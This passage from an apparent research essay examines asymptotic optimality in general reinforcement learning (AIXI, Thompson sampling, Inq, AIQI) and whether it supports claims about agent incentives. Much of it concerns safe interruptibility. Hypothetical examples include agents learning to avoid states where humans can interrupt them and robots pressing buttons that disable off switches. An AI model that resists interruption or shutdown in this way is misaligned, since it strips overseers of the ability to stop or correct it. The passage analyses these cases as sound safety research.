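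The problem appears in the earlier example of two levers, where an agent with γ = 0.9 that gives lever B only a 10% chance of being the better one never tries it. If B does give 0.8 and lever A gives 0.5, the value gap is 0.3 at every step, so the agent fails even the weak criterion. Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. But choosing a better prior cannot fix the failure of asymptotic optimality if the prior still gives positive weight to all computable environments, because Orseau's theorem, as Leike states and proves it, covers every Bayes-optimal policy with such a prior.

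The proof uses an environment where one action gives a reward of 1/2 and the other leads into a long corridor without rewards. An agent that enters the corridor at step t has a value of at most 1/t, because the corridor takes up nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent enters infinitely often. A Bayesian agent's predictions of its future rewards become accurate over time, so the value it predicts when it enters must approach zero.

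But the agent's data never contradict the true environment, so the weight of that environment never falls below its initial value w. Avoiding the corridor is worth 1/2 in that environment, so the agent must always predict a value of at least w/2 for its best plan. These two conclusions are incompatible, so the agent eventually stops entering the corridor. Another environment could be identical up to that point but later offer higher rewards to an agent that takes the neglected action. In that environment, the Bayes-optimal agent never finds the higher rewards, and the gap is 1/2 at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

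AIXI's weakness is in how it chooses actions, since its inference works well. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI can become optimal by learning from the histories another policy generates, if any policy can. So if something else explores enough, AIXI can learn what it needs from the resulting history. Leike also describes a case in which AIXI needs no such help. In Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring every state then takes up a vanishing share of the horizon, so the agent loses almost no reward by doing it.

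### Exploring for a whole horizon

To be asymptotically optimal in general environments, an agent has to explore infinitely often, for an entire effective horizon each time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. Shorter trials can miss a reward that appears only after a long sequence of actions, as in the proof of part 1.

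Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that is weakly optimal with probability 1 under geometric discounting. From a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments, it takes the first one consistent with its history and normally follows the best policy for that environment. At each step i, with probability 1/i, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log i steps. The bursts keep occurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. Sooner or later, one matches the best policy for the true environment for long enough to expose any important error in the agent's model. Exploration should take up only on the order of a hundred of the first million steps. No computer could run the agent, because no program can find the first consistent environment on the list.

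BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, is more selective about when it explores and also works in random environments. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. It then spends a whole effective horizon following the plan it expects to change its beliefs the most. Because the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so these exploration periods become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

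BayesExp has the drawback of valuing all information equally. Leike and colleagues point out that it explores even parts of an environment already known to have low reward. Optimistic agents avoid this by planning as if the most favorable environment consistent with their data were the true one, so they explore only where they might find high rewards. Cohen and colleagues report that optimism achieves weak asymptotic optimality in a restricted set of environments.

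### Thompson sampling and convergence in mean

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems, also tends to explore where rewards might be high. In the version for general environments, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. With the two levers, each draw has a 10% chance of making the agent act as though B gives 0.8. It learns nothing about B from pulling A, so this chance stays at 10% until it tries B, which happens on average at the tenth draw. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs and γ = 0.9 never tries B.

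Leike explains intuitively why this works. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates its rewards, it receives less than expected and learns that the environment is wrong. An environment that underestimates rewards may not be ruled out this way, since its best policy may never reach the rewards that would refute it. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw it, or others much like it, and receives higher rewards than the pessimistic environment predicts. This argument is easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In random ones, low rewards may be due to chance rather than a wrong model, and Leike's proof uses a different, statistical argument.

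The theorem in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) is that the value gap converges to zero *in mean*:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

This guarantee of convergence in mean holds for every environment in a countable class, with no condition on how the horizon grows. If we run the same agent many times in the same environment, the average gap across runs at step t goes to zero as t increases. Because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to convergence in probability, where the share of runs with a gap above any fixed threshold goes to zero. Weak optimality instead requires that, in almost every run, the gap averaged over time goes to zero.

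Weak asymptotic optimality and convergence in mean do not imply each other. The agent that errs at every time step that is a perfect square is weakly asymptotically optimal in the bandit problem. But with γ = 0.9, its value at those steps is at least 1/30 below the optimal value in every run, so the gap does not converge to zero in mean.

For the reverse case, we can divide an agent's life into stages that double in length, with stage j lasting from step 2^j to step 2^(j+1). At the start of stage j, the agent decides with probability 1/j to pull the worse lever throughout the stage, and otherwise pulls the better one. The chance that it is pulling the worse lever goes to zero, so the gap converges to zero in mean. But the probabilities 1/j have an infinite sum, so almost every run contains infinitely many stages spent on the worse lever. At the end of each such stage, the agent has spent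 at least half its life on that lever, so its average gap does not converge to zero.

This difference matters because the literature describes Thompson sampling inconsistently. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) call it weakly asymptotically optimal and cite the 2016 result. Their 2020 paper repeats the description. But Leike proves convergence in mean and explicitly leaves weak optimality open. The theorem implies that the expected lifetime average of the gap goes to zero, so at any sufficiently late step the average is small in nearly all runs. The example with doubling stages shows that the average need not eventually stay small in almost every run.

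Leike shows that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In his example, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 at each step, and a two-step detour gives nothing. The class also contains environments in which the detour leads to a higher reward from some later step onward, so the agent has to keep testing it. Suppose the agent draws one of those environments and takes the first step of the detour. With γ = 0.9, turning back would then be worth 0.45. But the agent follows the policy it has drawn for a whole effective horizon, so it takes the second step too, and its value is at most 0.405. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value therefore returns to at least 0.045 infinitely often. Leike expects that drawing a new environment at every step could achieve strong optimality, given strong assumptions about the discount function.

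### How random exploration makes strong optimality possible

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved that their agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Until then, it was unknown whether any policy could achieve this. The result does not contradict part 1 of Theorem 8, because Inq chooses some actions at random. A random policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring approaches zero.

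The up/down environment shows how this gets around the proof. With γ = 0.9, an agent has to play down three times in a row to find the hidden reward. Suppose it plays down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, independently of its other choices. In the original environment, where down is worthless, it would on average play down about 15,000 times in the first million steps and complete about 14 runs of three. It keeps completing such runs forever, because the probability of starting one at step t is about 1/t. So there is no step T after which the second environment's reward could be placed without the agent eventually finding it. But the probability of playing down at any given step still goes to zero, and so does the value gap.

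A fixed schedule like this does not work in every environment. An environment may respond to exploration only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t would explore at these steps only once in total, on average, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that a schedule that declines more slowly can still miss rarer opportunities.

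Inq instead bases its probability of exploring on how much it expects to learn. At each step, it considers exploratory plans of every length m that it could begin now or could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. Each plan is the one with the highest expected information gain for its length and starting point. Inq takes a plan's next action with a probability proportional to the plan's expected information gain, up to 1/(m²(m+1)). Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs.

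The maximum keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and it also means that Inq rarely completes long plans. For a three-step plan, the maximum is 1/36 per step, so the probability of completing it through draws of that plan alone is at most 1/36³ = 1/46,656. This seems inefficient, but because Inq never commits to finishing a plan, it avoids the repeated drops in value that prevent Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal.

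Inq's prior also has finite entropy, so the expected information gain from every plan goes to zero, and so does Inq's exploration. If Inq remained uncertain about the outcome of some plan, that plan would still offer information, and Inq would keep trying it. Its beliefs about every plan of any fixed length therefore become accurate, and its non-exploratory actions become close to optimal.

The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for any ε > 0, some fixed number of steps contains all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, regardless of the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the weights 1/(k(k+1)) do not.

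### AIXI variants that are nearly optimal

Recent work relaxes the strong definition by allowing a small permanent gap ε. Kim and Lee call a policy strongly asymptotically ε-optimal if, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any level higher than ε. They prove that their agent AIQI can achieve this for any positive ε. AIQI predicts its own future discounted reward for each action, without modeling its environment as AIXI does. It picks the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores at random, which it does at a constant rate.

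For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires an exploration rate of at most one step in a thousand. This rate never declines, so the agent explores infinitely often at any recurring opportunity, even one that comes only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. But the agent also loses a little reward to random actions forever, so the theorem guarantees a small gap rather than one that vanishes.

The theorem also assumes what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's set of hypotheses includes the correct distribution of its future rewards. This is nontrivial because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy this assumption with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

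Their method also applies to Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI. Self-AIXI learns models of the environment and its own policy, and uses both to predict the value of each action instead of planning ahead. The original optimality proof relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They prove without those assumptions that Self-AIXI with a constant rate of random exploration is nearly optimal in the same sense as AIQI.

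Kim and Lee cite Theorem 8 for the claim that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4. The proof of part 1 as written supports this only for ε below 1/8. A policy that is allowed a larger gap could keep taking the action "down" in blocks in the first environment, and would then find the reward in the second. The claim does hold for AIXI, because the corridor argument gives a gap of 1/2.

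AIQI also has a weakness when it learns from histories that another policy generated. It learns to predict the rewards that follow each action if the other policy makes the later choices, and the action that looks best under this assumption may be a poor one for AIQI. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can remain clearly suboptimal in such cases even where some other policy would become optimal. AIXI is guaranteed to succeed in those cases, but it can fail when it has to gather its own data.

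## From asymptotic optimality to a claim about incentives

The closest precedent for inferring incentives from asymptotic optimality is Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted a human to be able to interrupt a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They defined success by what the agent learns in the limit, using Lattimore and Hutter's criterion.

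### Safe interruptibility

"Safely Interruptible Agents" opens with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down if it is outside and carry it in. Carrying therefore earns at most 0.5 per trip on average, so a robot that treats the shutdowns as part of its task learns to stay inside and sort, even though carrying is more important.

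Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. The agent has a base policy π, which comes from its learning algorithm, and an interruption policy π^INT, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. A function I(h) between 0 and 1 states how strongly the history h calls for an interruption, and a number θ_t limits how often such calls take effect at step t. The agent's actual behavior is a mixture of the two policies:

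$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h_{<t})=\theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h_{<t})+\big(1-\theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

The base policy is *safely interruptible* in a class of environments if, for every choice of I and π^INT, there is a sequence θ_t rising to 1 such that

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

for every environment μ in the class. In the weak version, only the time-average of this gap has to go to zero. The formula looks like Lattimore and Hutter's, but the interrupted agent produces the history, while the value on the right belongs to the base policy without interruptions. The agent must learn, despite all the interruptions so far, to act as well as possible on the assumption that no more will come. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) paraphrases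 the definition in the same way.

An agent that maximizes the reward it will actually get can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can get a reward of 0.9 and stay, or get 1 and move to the second state. There it gets another 1, unless a human interrupts and forces it to take an action worth 0. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the agent gets more reward by staying in the first state forever, so it learns to avoid the only state where a human could interrupt it. Its value is then 0.9, whereas the best uninterrupted policy has a value of 1, so the gap stays at 0.1.

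Q-learning satisfies the strong version in finite Markov decision processes where the agent can get from any state to any other. Its learning rates have to shrink at a suitable pace, its base policy has to become greedy, and it has to keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and θ is set to 1 − 1/√n. On the 10,000th visit, the agent explores 1% of the time and 99% of calls for an interruption take effect. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is then at least 1/n on the nth visit, and because these chances have an infinite sum, it never stops trying any action.

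Ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak version because it learns the value of the policy it follows, including the effect of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by switching, in effect, to the Virtual Sarsa rule. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search over policies directly have an easy fix.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so for general environments "Safely Interruptible Agents" uses Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in random bursts. The paper proves that a modified version is weakly safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments. The main modification is to start bursts with a probability of about 1/(2√t) instead of 1/t. This allows θ_t to rise as 1 − 1/log(t+1), which is about 0.93 at step one million. With the original schedule, θ_t would be only about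 0.62 by then.

Orseau and Armstrong offer this theorem as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward. They write that their agent "will not try to prevent a human operator" from interrupting it. This conclusion about what an agent will try to do needs a further argument, because the theorem is about a value gap.

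### The argument in five steps

The literature does not contain that argument in one piece. Reconstructed from the definitions, it goes as follows:

1. The true environment belongs to a certain class.
2. The agent is asymptotically optimal in that class.
3. So the agent's value gap vanishes in the true environment.
4. An agent with a vanishing value gap acts as an optimal policy does.
5. So the agent has the incentives of an optimal policy.

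If the argument worked, researchers could analyze the optimal policy for a problem and apply the results to any sufficiently good learner. They would not have to decide whether to include the agent's initial ignorance in the diagram, because the prior would stop mattering in the limit and the diagram with the true rewards would be the right one. They also would not need to know which algorithm the agent uses, since Thompson sampling and Inq would have the same incentives. A theorem about learning would replace Everitt and colleagues' appeal to increasing intelligence.

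The third step follows from the first two by definition, although "vanishes" can mean in every run, in mean, or only on average over time. Even a sound version of the argument would describe the agent's behavior only in the limit, starting from wherever the agent has ended up, even if that is a trap. The first, fourth and fifth steps have separate problems.

### Agents that do not fit in their own class

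An agent can be asymptotically optimal in a class and still do badly in an environment outside it. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose models exclude the true environment. They cite the case of a monopolist who chooses between two prices and considers two models of demand, both wrong. Her price never settles. In general, such a learner comes to believe the models that best fit the data produced by her past actions, so changing her mix of actions can change which wrong model fits best. The long-run frequencies of her actions may converge even though she takes different actions at different times under different beliefs. An optimal policy is then a poor guide to her behavior.

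The natural remedy is to use a class large enough that it must include the real world, such as all computable environments. But Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. So an agent that meets the second condition in this class must be uncomputable, which means it can't be part of a computable world.

The first condition concerns only how observations and rewards depend on the agent's actions, so it could still hold if everything around the agent were computable. It fails if the environment has to calculate what the agent would do, for example because it contains a copy of the agent, a supervisor who simulates the agent exactly, or an opponent of equal power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game's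 world from outside it.

Wyeth and Hutter also analyze the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single universal prior for the whole sequence of actions and observations, so it predicts its own actions too. They prove that in a simple environment where each reward copies the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never learns to predict the rewards reliably. Rescaling the prior so that its predicted probabilities sum to 1 fixes this for all deterministic computable environments.

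In both results, an adversary can choose the actions, and no one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence itself. Even accurate prediction would not guarantee asymptotic optimality, as ordinary AIXI shows.

A more successful approach enlarges the class until it includes the agents. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give every program access to a reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee also use. A program can query this oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability above p. A program could therefore query which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle answers such a query at random, with equal chances, so the program's two outputs are equally likely and neither answer is wrong.

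The resulting class contains every computable environment, as well as environments with other agents that use the same oracle. If all the agents are asymptotically optimal in mean, then for any ε > 0 the probability that a given agent is within ε of its best response to the others approaches 1. Agents that use Thompson sampling converge in this way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller proofs and shows that the agents don't need to know at the start that the others exist.

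However, the prior's weights must sum to 1, and a program with access to the oracle must be able to compute them to any desired precision. The simplicity priors that researchers usually give AIXI have weights that sum to less than 1, so a Thompson sampler using one would sometimes fail to draw an environment.

Having the true environment in the class does not make an agent asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to never receiving reward again after any deviation, so neither deviates. Both players are Bayes-optimal and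 give the true environment a positive probability.

Reflective oracles also leave the agents uncomputable. The best available versions are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their choices ever more closely without being able to calculate how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but consider its assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. For a computer with finite resources, the first two conditions still conflict if the class contains all computable environments. Both can hold for a smaller class, but then one has to argue that the real environment is in it.

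*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, and proves that its agents converge to equilibria in which each policy is approximately best according to the agent's own beliefs. These policies are not best responses in the usual sense, because the agents form beliefs about entire universes, themselves included, and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of such an agent, each can expect the other to do as it does, and so cooperate.

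The value gap instead compares policies in a fixed environment. In a single round against a twin that will cooperate, defecting yields more reward. An agent of this kind can therefore have the true universe among its hypotheses, learn to predict it accurately, and still act against the incentives it would have according to the five-step argument.

### What a vanishing gap implies about actions

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its depot along either of two equally long corridors, and one of them crosses a floor button that disables the robot's off switch. Both routes have a value of 0.8, so the robot has a value gap of zero whether it always takes the corridor with the button, never takes it, or alternates. A robot that behaves in any of these ways can be strongly asymptotically optimal, so the criterion does not require either route. Under the asymptotic-optimality definition, the robot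 has no incentive either to disable its off switch or to leave it alone.

The optimal-policy reading leads to the same conclusion, since it counts behavior as incentivized only if all optimal policies have it in common. The conclusion is reasonable as long as nobody takes "no incentive to disable the switch" to mean that the robot won't disable it.

Orseau and Armstrong's conclusion needs the same qualification. Their definition evaluates the base policy as if interruptions had stopped, so pressing a button that prevents interruptions does not affect the gap if the agent loses no reward by doing so. A robot that presses the button every morning can therefore count as safely interruptible. Their theorem supports the claim that the agent gains nothing, by the measure it learns to maximize, from preventing interruptions, but not the stronger claim that it will not prevent them. *AI Safety Gridworlds*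 makes a similar inference in predicting that an agent indifferent to interruptions will leave such a button unused. This is right if the agent loses some reward by pressing the button, for example because it has to take a detour to reach it.

For actions that do cost something, a vanishing gap has definite consequences. Let δ be the loss of value from taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. If the agent takes a with probability π(a | h), its value gap is at least π(a | h) · δ, so

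$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\le\;\frac{V^{*}(h)-V^{\pi}(h)}{\delta}.$$

If the action lowers value by 0.03 and the gap is 0.0003, the agent takes it with a probability of at most 1%. As long as the loss from an action stays above some fixed positive amount, the probability of taking it goes to zero under strong optimality, and the average probability goes to zero under weak optimality. So a version of the fourth step does hold, in which the agent gradually gives up such actions.

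How much behavior asymptotic optimality rules out depends on the discount function. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), losing a reward of 1 at step t lowers value by only 1/(t+1). As the agent ages, an action that only loses a single reward therefore lowers value by almost nothing, and even strong asymptotic optimality stops ruling it out. An agent like AIQI, with a guarantee that allows a permanent gap of 0.1 from the optimal value, may keep taking actions that lower value by less than 0.1 forever.

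An action can also keep happening without limit even as the fraction of steps on which it happens approaches zero. Suppose Orseau and Armstrong's modified agent runs a factory, with no one interrupting it. At each step it can treat its waste for a reward of 1 or dump it in a river for a reward of 0. Once it has learned these rewards, it dumps waste only during its bursts of random exploration, which last about log t steps. In the first million steps it starts about 1,000 bursts, which total about 12,000 steps, and it dumps waste on half of those steps, or about 6,000 times. By step one trillion it has dumped waste about 13 million times.

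The share of steps spent dumping has meanwhile fallen from 0.6% to about 0.001%, and is still heading to zero. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, so under the asymptotic-optimality definition it has an incentive to treat its waste. But people who live downstream care about the total amount of waste in the river, which has no upper bound. Requiring strong asymptotic optimality would not bound the total either, because it also allows infinitely many mistakes.

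The fourth step is therefore safest for claims about what the agent usually does, when doing otherwise would noticeably lower its reward. It is weakest for side effects that don't lower the agent's reward and for harms that are serious even when rare, and AI safety researchers worry about both.

### Situations the agent never meets

Claims about incentives are partly claims about what would happen if things were different. Response incentives, for example, depend on how decisions would change under an intervention. But asymptotic optimality constrains the agent only on the histories it actually produces.

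Suppose two warehouse robots behave identically except that one would stop at the sound of a fire alarm and the other would carry on. If the alarm never rings, they produce the same histories and have the same value gap, so both can be asymptotically optimal. Requiring the agent to succeed in other environments in the class, including some where the alarm rings, does not solve this problem. If the alarm first rings at step one million, an asymptotically optimal agent may respond wrongly to the first ring, or to the first thousand, as long as it eventually learns. An intervention that creates an unfamiliar situation puts the agent back in a period of learning that the guarantee does not cover.

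Leike and colleagues come across this limit in their multi-agent results. Agents that know the environment and one another's policies can act optimally even after histories that never occur, but agents that have to learn generally do not, because they cannot learn about parts of the environment they never interact with. Esponda and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in beliefs. The data may settle what a learner believes about the actions she keeps taking, but not what she believes about other actions.

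The fifth step is better justified when the hypothetical situation also occurs naturally. In the grade-prediction example, changing an applicant's race may change the school in the predictor's input, but a predictor that has processed many applicants will already have processed students from that school. Suppose the alternative observation always had probability at least p. If a large value gap would follow it with probability q, the overall probability of a large gap is at least pq. Under strong optimality or convergence in mean, the overall probability goes to zero, so q must too. With p = 0.1, a large gap is at most ten times as likely after the alternative observation as it is overall.

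Asymptotic optimality requires exploration, which also helps, but the agent can test only situations that its own actions can bring about. If the robot can't set off the fire alarm, it can't learn how to respond to the alarm by exploring.

For instrumental control incentives, it matters whether the agent decides once or many times. In the recommender example, the system chooses a single post, so an analyst who knows how posts affect moods and clicks can work out what reward the same post would have brought if the user had been calm, without knowing anything else about the system's behavior. If the system chooses a long series of posts, the analyst also needs to know what it would later have shown a user who had stayed calm. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues mention that one can reduce a longer problem to a single decision by specifying policies for the later decisions. But if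 the system has angered all its users, asymptotic optimality may not determine its policy for calm ones, which this reduction would require.

Safe interruptibility itself depends on a hypothetical, namely how well the agent would do if interruptions stopped. Orseau and Armstrong can prove something about this because they keep θ_t below 1, so the agent sometimes chooses its own action in situations where humans usually intervene. At step one million, about 7% of even the clearest calls to interrupt their universal agent would have no effect. If every call took effect from the start, the agent might never learn what it could achieve in those situations, and the guarantee could fail.

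## Why an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal

The value gap between the agent and the best policy is measured from the history the agent has produced. If that history has led the agent into a trap, the best policy also starts in the trap, so the gap can be zero.

Suppose an agent can either work, which gives a reward of 0.6, or press a button. Pressing gives a reward of 0.1, and so does every later step, whatever the agent does. An agent that presses at the first step has a value of 0.1 where 0.6 was available, so its gap is 0.5. From the second step onward, no policy has a value above 0.1, so the gap is zero. The average gap after n steps is 0.5/n, which also goes to zero. The agent therefore meets both the strong and the weak definition in this environment, even though after 1,000 steps it has collected a total reward of 100, compared with 600 for an agent that never presses.

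If we add a third action, resting, which pays nothing, then an agent that never presses but rests every tenth step collects a total reward of 540 in 1,000 steps, more than five times as much as the agent in the trap. Its average gap settles at 0.06, so it fails to meet even the weak definition.

When Lattimore and Hutter introduced asymptotic optimality, they noted that an agent counts as optimal even if its own policy led it into a "hell" state that it cannot escape. They think this problem is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes are permanent. PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantees for Markov decision processes have the same problem. They bound the number of steps on which an agent does noticeably worse than the best it could do from its current state, and the agent that presses the button has exactly one such step. Replacing the asymptotic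 limit with a bound on the number of errors therefore would not remove the problem, which comes from judging the agent only against what it can still achieve from its current state.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, go further and observe that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps. They describe traps as inescapable parts of the environment with a simple optimal policy but possibly very low rewards. Because the optimal policy is simple, an agent in a trap has almost nothing left to learn. In the button example, an agent that might otherwise have acted suboptimally is certain to act optimally after one press.

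Leike and colleagues write that asymptotic optimality provides "no incentive to the agent to avoid traps", since all actions inside a trap are equally bad and therefore optimal. This holds in the button example. If the trap instead contained two levers that gave rewards of 0.1 and 0, the agent would still have to learn to pull the better one, because asymptotic optimality requires it to eventually act as well as the trap allows.

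### Counting from the first step

Regret is the usual measure of what an agent has lost since the beginning. For a policy π in an environment μ, the regret after m steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big].$$

The regret R_m is the most reward that any policy could expect over the first m steps, minus what the agent's policy can expect. Rewards are not discounted, and the competing policy starts at step 1, before any action has been taken. An agent that presses the button at once has a regret of 0.5m, or 500 after 1,000 steps. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which means that R_m/m goes to zero, but this agent's ratio stays at 0.5.

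Regret seems to be the better criterion, but no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in general environments. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's. In one environment, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever, and in another the two actions are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so whichever action it starts with, it has a regret of m over m steps in one of the environments. Tossing a coin gives a regret of m/2 in both. Asymptotic optimality has the opposite defect, since every policy satisfies it in both environments because nothing the agent does after the first step affects its reward.

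The best-known regret bounds avoid this difficulty by assuming there are no traps. For Markov decision processes, they grow with the diameter, which is roughly the number of steps an agent needs to get from any state to any other. Once the agent has pressed the button, it can never get back to work, so the diameter is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing.

### When mistakes can be undone

Leike found a condition on the environment that connects the two criteria. An environment μ is *recoverable* if

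$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where π*_μ is the optimal policy for μ. Both terms contain the optimal value V*, so both assume perfect behavior from step t onward. They differ only in who acted before that. In one case the optimal policy did, and in the other an arbitrary policy π, chosen to make the difference as large as possible. The condition requires the effect of those earlier actions on the agent's prospects to fade. With the button it does not, because the optimal value is 0.6 for an agent that has always worked and 0.1 for one that has pressed, however late the comparison.

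Suppose pressing instead drops the agent into a pit, where it can climb out in 20 steps, with a reward of 0.1 each, and then go back to work. With γ = 0.9, those 20 steps carry about 88% of the discount weight, so the optimal value is about 0.44 lower for an agent at the bottom of the pit than for one still at work. The gap is the same at step 100 and at step one million, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can always get out.

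The result changes if the effective horizon grows. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike calls subgeometric, the next 20 steps account for about 10% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 1% at step one million. The loss from being in the pit is therefore about 0.05 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step one million, and it keeps shrinking. For this reason, Leike and colleagues treat recoverability as depending partly on the discount function.

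With a growing horizon, a decision process with finitely many states is recoverable if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in finite expected time. Leike calls such a process *weakly communicating*. An *ergodic* process is one where every policy does this, which is a stricter requirement. The pit fails it if the agent can choose not to climb out. Cohen and colleagues, however, use "ergodic" for environments where some policy can reach every state from every other.

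Leike's theorem says that if an environment is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, then the policy's regret is sublinear. It makes three assumptions about the discount function:

- Every step has positive weight. Otherwise the agent could throw away all the reward on steps that don't count.
- The weights never increase. If they swung up and down, the agent might sacrifice reward on the steps with low weight.
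- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise exploration could keep taking up a fixed share of the agent's life.

Geometric discounting satisfies all three, but as the pit example shows, it makes recoverability a very demanding condition. Subgeometric discounting also satisfies them, and its horizon grows over time. At step 10,000, about 90% of the remaining discount weight lies in the next 470 steps, and at step one million, about 90% lies in the next 4,600.

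The proof compares the agent with a rival that follows the best policy for the first m steps. Recoverability implies that the best value (expected discounted future reward) available from the agent's position gets close to the best available from the rival's. Asymptotic optimality implies that the agent's own value gets close to the best available from its position. So after some step t₀, the rival's value is never more than a small amount ε above the agent's.

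It remains to turn a statement about discounted rewards into one about plain totals. Leike shows, using the assumptions about the weights, that

$$R_m \;\le\; t_0+n\,\varepsilon+H_m(\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where n is the number of steps from t₀ to m, and H_m(ε) is the number of steps after m that contain all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. The agent may lose everything before t₀ and about ε per step after that. The last term is needed because values near step m also depend on rewards after m, which regret ignores. With subgeometric weights, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the bound at step one million is about 29,300, or 0.03 per step. As m grows, the bound per step falls toward ε, and since the argument works for any positive ε, the regret per step goes to zero.

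Thompson sampling converges in mean for any discount function, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment that meets these conditions. The theorem is less useful for Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proved strongly optimal, because their proof needs a bounded horizon. Geometric discounting has a bounded horizon, and under it even the pit is not recoverable. The theorem then applies mainly to environments like the two levers, where past choices do not affect what is available later.

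*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* calls the recoverability assumption unavoidable. Without it, even the optimal policy can have linear regret, because discounting makes it favor near-term reward. Suppose the button gives a reward of 1 per step for 20 steps, then 0.1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, pressing it immediately has a value of about 0.89, so the optimal policy does that. Its total reward after 1,000 steps is 118, while a policy that works for 980 steps and then presses the button gets 608.

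### Why textbook settings hide the problem

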